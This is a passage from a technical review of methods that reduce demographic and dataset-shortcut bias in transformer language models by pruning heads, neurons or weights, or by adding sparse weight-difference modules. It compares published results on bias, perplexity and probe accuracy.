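### Deleting the heads that add most bias

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, proposed a rule for deleting whole heads, called FASP, and tested it on biased output. They gave models prompts such as "I'm a trans girl" and had a classifier rate the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. If T_s is the toxicity for subgroup s and T̄ is the average over all subgroups, the bias is

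$$\text{bias} = \sum_{s}\bigl|\,\bar T - T_s\,\bigr|$$

averaged over the prompts. With two subgroups at 0.6 and 0.8, the bias is 0.2.

FASP deletes each head in turn and records two differences:

$$z_{\text{bias}}(h) = \text{bias}_{\text{with } h} - \text{bias}_{\text{without } h}, \qquad z_{\text{ppl}}(h) = \text{ppl}_{\text{with } h} - \text{ppl}_{\text{without } h}$$

Here ppl is *perplexity*, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. FASP protects the share γ of heads whose deletion would raise perplexity most. It then deletes the heads with the highest z_bias from the rest. For GPT-2 with γ = 0.3, it protects 43 of the 144 heads, so deleting a tenth of all heads means deleting 14 of the other 101.

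Pruning heads by this rule reduced gender bias in all six models that Zayed and colleagues tried, by 8% (Llama 2) to 39.5% (one of two GPT-Neo models), without any fine-tuning. Both parts of the rule were necessary, because ranking heads by bias alone usually reduced bias further but often raised perplexity to unacceptable levels, and ranking them by perplexity alone didn't reliably reduce bias.

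Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of deleting several heads don't simply add up. Like the ranking of CLIP's dimensions, their scores ignore redundancy, so two heads that carry the same biased information can both get low scores. Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, therefore searched over combinations of heads. Their search switches one random head on or off at a time and keeps the change if it lowers

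$$\varepsilon\cdot\text{bias} + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot\text{perplexity}$$

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It sometimes also accepts a change for the worse, with a probability that falls over time, to avoid getting stuck.

Testing a single combination of deleted heads on Llama 2 takes about 13 minutes, which is far too slow for such a search. Dasu and colleagues instead trained two small networks to predict bias and perplexity from the list of deleted heads. The networks can assess about 2,940 combinations per second, but collecting 27,000 training examples and training the networks took around 1,900 GPU hours. The table gives gender bias followed by perplexity, both measured by Dasu and colleagues for all methods.

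| Model | Unpruned | FASP | Attention Pruning | Random heads, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 / 65.3 | 0.310 / 78.2 | 0.288 / 74.9 | 0.333 / 100.7 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402 / 43.6 | 0.270 / 58.1 | 0.255 / 52.1 | 0.292 / 56.3 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399 / 35.6 | 0.221 / 47.2 | 0.241 / 41.9 | 0.168 / 54 million |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435 / 17.4 | 0.339 / 19.4 | 0.285 / 18.5 | 0.406 / 17.4 |
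| GPT-J 6B | 0.446 / 11.7 | 0.288 / 13.2 | 0.264 / 13.2 | 0.379 / 14.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.400 / 6.8 | 0.342 / 6.8 | 0.316 / 7.2 | 0.377 / 9.5 |

Attention Pruning leaves less bias than FASP in five of the six models, though on GPT-2 the difference is smaller than the variation between samples of generated text. The perplexity comparison is less informative because Dasu and colleagues ran FASP with the share of deleted heads that gave the lowest bias, and deleting fewer heads might have raised perplexity less.

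GPT-Neo 125M has its lowest bias after random pruning, but its perplexity is then 54 million and it can no longer produce meaningful text. Dasu and colleagues point out that meaningless text has low bias by default. On GPT-2, the best random deletion achieved about three quarters of Attention Pruning's bias reduction at a slightly higher perplexity, so much of the gain on that model may not depend on finding the right heads. On the three largest models, the choice of heads clearly mattered.

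Masks chosen to reduce gender bias also reduced other biases. In all six models, Attention Pruning lowered the toxicity gaps for race, nationality, sexual orientation and age. For Llama 2, the gap for race fell from 0.458 to 0.385. Zayed and colleagues found similar effects, except that religious bias rose slightly in DistilGPT-2. The heads may handle several attributes at once or, more simply, the masks may reduce toxicity overall. A mask that makes every continuation 20% less toxic would shrink all these gaps by 20% without affecting how the model represents any group.

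### Deleting a head or only part of it

A head that responds to gender may also help the model keep track of pronouns. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, compared deleting 20 heads with removing only four directions from the output of each. To find the directions, Jahan swapped the gendered pronouns in up to 400 sentences and recorded how each head's output changed. If the rows of V are the four directions that account for most of the change, the new output is

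$$x' = x - V^\top V x$$

This is a projection like those in INLP and LEACE, applied inside selected heads. The bias measure is again based on the model's output. It is the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities the model assigns to the original and swapped pronouns.

| Model | Gap: unchanged / heads deleted / directions removed | Perplexity: unchanged / heads deleted / directions removed |
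|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.8 / 2.2 / 2.5 | 13.6 / 25.2 / 14.5 |
| BERT | 46.0 / 20.7 / 19.1 | 12.1 / 13.4 / 12.0 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 / 4.5 / 7.0 | 126.2 / 311.9 / 135.3 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 / 10.5 / 9.8 | 71.4 / 96.3 / 75.6 |

Removing directions did about as well as deleting heads on three of the models and somewhat worse on DistilGPT-2, but it damaged language modelling much less on all four. The two methods ranked heads slightly differently, but at least 15 of the 20 heads they chose were the same, so most of the difference must come from what each method did to the heads. These results suggest that a whole head is too coarse a unit for removing gender information.

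However, Jahan used the same sentences to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the gap. On StereoSet, a separate collection of stereotyped sentences, neither method consistently improved the results.

### Neurons against heads

In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) compared pruning heads with pruning neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again measuring bias in the model's output. They asked the model how much to offer for an item, such as a car or a piano, sold by a person whose name suggested they were Black or white. They used 64 names and collected 100 answers for each. The measure was the average offer to Black sellers minus the average offer to white sellers, divided by the standard deviation. Without pruning, it averaged −0.59 over the ten items, out of 30, with the largest gaps.

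A neuron's score was its activation times its outgoing weights, summed over the prompt. A head's score was the largest attention weight that any later token gave to the name. Ma and colleagues then deleted the neurons that ranked in the top 40% for Black names but not in the top 35% for white names, and the heads that ranked in the top 40 for Black names but not in the top 5 for white names.

| Prompts used to choose the mask | Neurons deleted | Heads deleted |
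|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The nine other items | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Nine prompts about other matters | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Neuron masks left a smaller gap in every row. At least 98% of the answers stayed within the unpruned model's range of prices, so the pruned model still gave plausible offers, although this doesn't test its other abilities.

The two columns differ in more than unit size. The scoring rules measure different things, and the neuron masks also cover the feed-forward blocks, which head masks can't reach and where most of the deleted neurons were. The neuron masks also removed at least 5% of all neurons, because the top 40% can't fit into the top 35%, while the head masks for single prompts removed at most 40 of 1,024 heads, or 3.9%. Isolating the effect of unit size would require deleting single neurons inside the heads and using the same score for heads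 and neurons.

### Is racial bias specific to its domain?

Ma and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that racial bias is partly domain-specific, because what they describe as a mask for financial decisions reduces bias in commercial transactions by only about 40%. But only three of the nine prompts used to make the mask were about finance. Three were about services and three about leisure activities, such as how many hours a week a named person should set aside for pottery.

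A mask for several prompts contains only the units that Ma and colleagues' rule selects for every prompt. The mask from other domains was the smallest, so it may have had less effect simply because it deleted fewer neurons. Its size is also some evidence for their conclusion. The mask for the other items combined nine prompts too but contained more neurons, so the selected neurons differ more between domains than between items. We still can't tell whether the neurons in the smaller mask are less relevant to purchases or just too few. Deleting an equally small random subset of the neurons in the mask for the other items would help to answer this.

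The prompts differ in wording as well as domain. All ten purchase prompts use the same sentence with a different item, while the other prompts use different sentences and ask for hours, hourly rates or percentages. The neurons might therefore be specific to the sentence rather than the domain. Ma and colleagues could have checked this by rephrasing the purchase prompt.

They also found that 12% to 16% of the neurons selected for a prompt from another domain were selected for a purchase prompt too. Chance alone would produce an overlap equal to the share of all neurons that the purchase mask deletes. That share is at least 5%, but they don't report the exact figure, so it is unclear how much of the overlap is due to chance.

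The 37% reduction suggests that some of the bias has a common source. I think the remaining 63% is weaker evidence that the rest is specific to purchases. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that models spread racial and ethnic cues over many internal units and can reuse the same units in different tasks, sometimes with biased results. A model could therefore represent race similarly across tasks but use it differently in each one. Ma and colleagues argue that legal responsibility should fall on the companies that deploy a model for a particular use, because those companies can prune for that use. Their argument needs only the practical finding that these masks transfer poorly, which could change with a better way of choosing masks.

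### When deleting neurons hardly changes the output

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, measured both the information about stereotypes that a probe could read from a model and the bias in the model's output. Given the head outputs for two sentences, the probe identified which one expressed a stereotype about 73% of the time for GPT-2 Small and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B. D'Souza then ranked the heads, and the individual output values of the most important heads, by how much they contributed to the probe's accuracy. Deleting about 20% of the heads reduced the probe to chance, as did deleting only about 5% of the individual output values.

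The smaller units therefore look like the better choice, but deleting them hardly changed which text the models preferred. GPT-2 favoured the stereotyped sentence in 56.0% of pairs before the deletion and 55.9% after it. For Llama, the share fell from 58.2% to 57.7%. A share of 50% would mean no preference.

D'Souza suggests that other units carry the same information and that some of it bypasses the heads. A probe that used only GPT-2's token vectors from before the first layer reached 73.4%. Each layer adds to these vectors, so the information in them can reach the output even if some heads are missing. The result for the probe may also be too optimistic, because the ranking was tailored to that probe and D'Souza doesn't mention training a new one after the deletions.

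Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, found a different problem with pruning feed-forward neurons: it can raise bias as well as lower it. They gave models pairs of prompts that differed in one demographic word and scored each neuron by the absolute difference in its average activation. Deleting at most 40 of the roughly 131,000 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.2 1B preserved 99.49% of its performance on reasoning and knowledge tests, but whether the bias in its answers rose or fell depended on how many neurons they deleted.

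This happens because an absolute difference ignores the direction of a neuron's effect. Suppose three neurons add 3, −2 and 1 to the model's preference for a stereotyped answer, for a total of 2. Deleting them in order of absolute size changes the total to −1, then 1, then 0. Zayed and colleagues' score avoids this problem because it measures whether deleting a head raises or lowers the bias. Martra and colleagues also mention earlier work on BERT that scored neurons by how much they favoured the stereotyped answer. In that work, deleting one to three neurons per stereotype consistently made the model less confident in that answer.

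### Single weights and dataset shortcuts

Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, pruned individual weights of BERT after fine-tuning it on three tasks. They targeted shortcuts in the datasets, not demographic bias. In MNLI, for example, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and it can often answer correctly by checking whether the two share many words. This shortcut fails on the HANS test set.

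As in FFW, the weights stay fixed, and a learned score for each weight decides whether the mask deletes it. The loss gives less importance to examples that a deliberately weak model can already solve, assuming that these are the ones where a shortcut works. The table shows accuracy with a very small BERT as the weak model. The columns after MNLI are tests on which common shortcuts fail.

| | MNLI | HANS | MNLI, negation | PAWS | FEVER Symmetric |
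|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 84.4% | 62.0% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 64.1% |
| Mask with ordinary loss | 83.2% | 64.2% | 77.9% | 37.6% | 63.3% |
| Mask with debiasing loss | 82.2% | 67.9% | 74.0% | 44.3% | 63.4% |
| Retraining with debiasing loss | 83.0% | 67.8% | 72.4% | 43.5% | 65.8% |

On HANS, the mask scored six points higher than the fine-tuned model and did as well as retraining the whole model with the same debiasing loss. Pruning with an ordinary loss gained only two points, so most of the improvement came from the debiasing loss.

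The other results are weaker. On PAWS, which tests paraphrase recognition, overall accuracy didn't change, although accuracy on non-paraphrases with many shared words rose from 23.4% to 28.6%. On FEVER Symmetric, which tests fact-checking, the mask was slightly worse than no mask. A weak model of normal size trained on only 500 examples gave a slightly better result, 64.9%.

The negation column shows that a mask can remove one shortcut and strengthen another. Words such as "not" often signal a contradiction in MNLI, but the sentences in this column contain such words and still follow from the other sentence in the pair. Accuracy on them fell by 4.5 points. The choice of weak model determines which shortcut the mask removes. When Meissner and colleagues used a weak model that was given only the second sentence, accuracy on negation rose to 79.0%, but the gain on HANS shrank to two points.

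These are all measures of output, and Meissner and colleagues didn't try larger units. On CivilComments, BISE also reduced BERT's reliance on a shortcut by deleting whole neurons. Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace's comparison on BERT remains the best evidence that weight masks leave less information that can be read out than neuron masks do.

The studies also disagree on where bias is located. Meissner and colleagues' masks deleted more weights from attention than from feed-forward blocks, and more from early layers. Ma and colleagues' masks deleted weights mostly from feed-forward blocks, and slightly more from later layers. The two groups studied different biases in different models, so both patterns may be right.

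### Small changes instead of deletions

Deleting a weight is one way of changing it. Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, allow any change but limit how many weights can change. Their method, ModDiffy, keeps BERT's weights θ and learns a separate set of differences δ for each protected attribute. To suppress gender and age together, one runs the model with weights

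$$\theta + \delta_{\text{gender}} + \delta_{\text{age}}$$

and leaving out a term switches that attribute's module off. At most 1% of the entries in each δ can differ from zero. Choosing −θᵢ as the change deletes weight i, but other values can do what no deletion can, as in the earlier example where two weights had to change from 0.5 to 1.

ModDiffy trains each module to preserve performance on the task, to make classifiers fail at predicting the attribute, and to change as few weights as possible. The module can be trained after the model is finished, which is comparable to pruning, or together with the model, in which case the model's own weights also change.

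Hauzenberger and colleagues measured how much information about the attribute could be read from the finished model. They froze the model, trained five new non-linear probes on it and reported the best one. The table shows that probe's accuracy in percent, averaged over the attribute's classes.

| Attribute | Guessing | No debiasing | All weights retrained | Module added afterwards | Module trained alongside |
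|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, in biographies | 50 | 67.2 | 56.9 | 61.6 | 53.7 |
| Dialect, in tweets | 50 | 93.0 | 84.5 | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Gender, in tweets | 50 | 70.4 | 52.3 | 57.0 | 53.0 |
| Age, in tweets | 20 | 53.6 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 30.1 |

Task accuracy never fell by more than 0.8 points. Modules added afterwards removed much of the readable information, but a new probe could still predict every attribute better than chance. These modules worked less well when they were trained to reduce the distance between the groups' vectors instead of being trained against a classifier. The probe then still recognised dialect 91.1% of the time.

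Among the modules trained alongside the model, the one for gender in tweets changed only 0.01% of BERT's weights, or about 11,000, while the one for age used the full 1%. These sizes don't show how many weights encode gender in an ordinary model, because the rest of the model was training at the same time and could adapt to the module. Small modules can also take up less storage than a mask that uses one bit per weight. With 32 bits each for a weight's position and its change, a module that changes 1% of BERT's 109 million weights takes up about 9 megabytes, compared with 14 for the mask.

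Hauzenberger and colleagues also combined separately trained modules for gender and age. With both modules in place, the probe predicted gender with 57.7% accuracy and age with 32.0%, almost the same as with each module alone (57.0% and 31.7%), so the modules didn't interfere with each other's effect. Task accuracy fell from 93.7% with either module to 92.3% with both. A single module trained for both attributes did better, with probe accuracy of 52.6% for gender and 30.9% for age and task accuracy of 93.6%, but it can't be switched off for one attribute alone.
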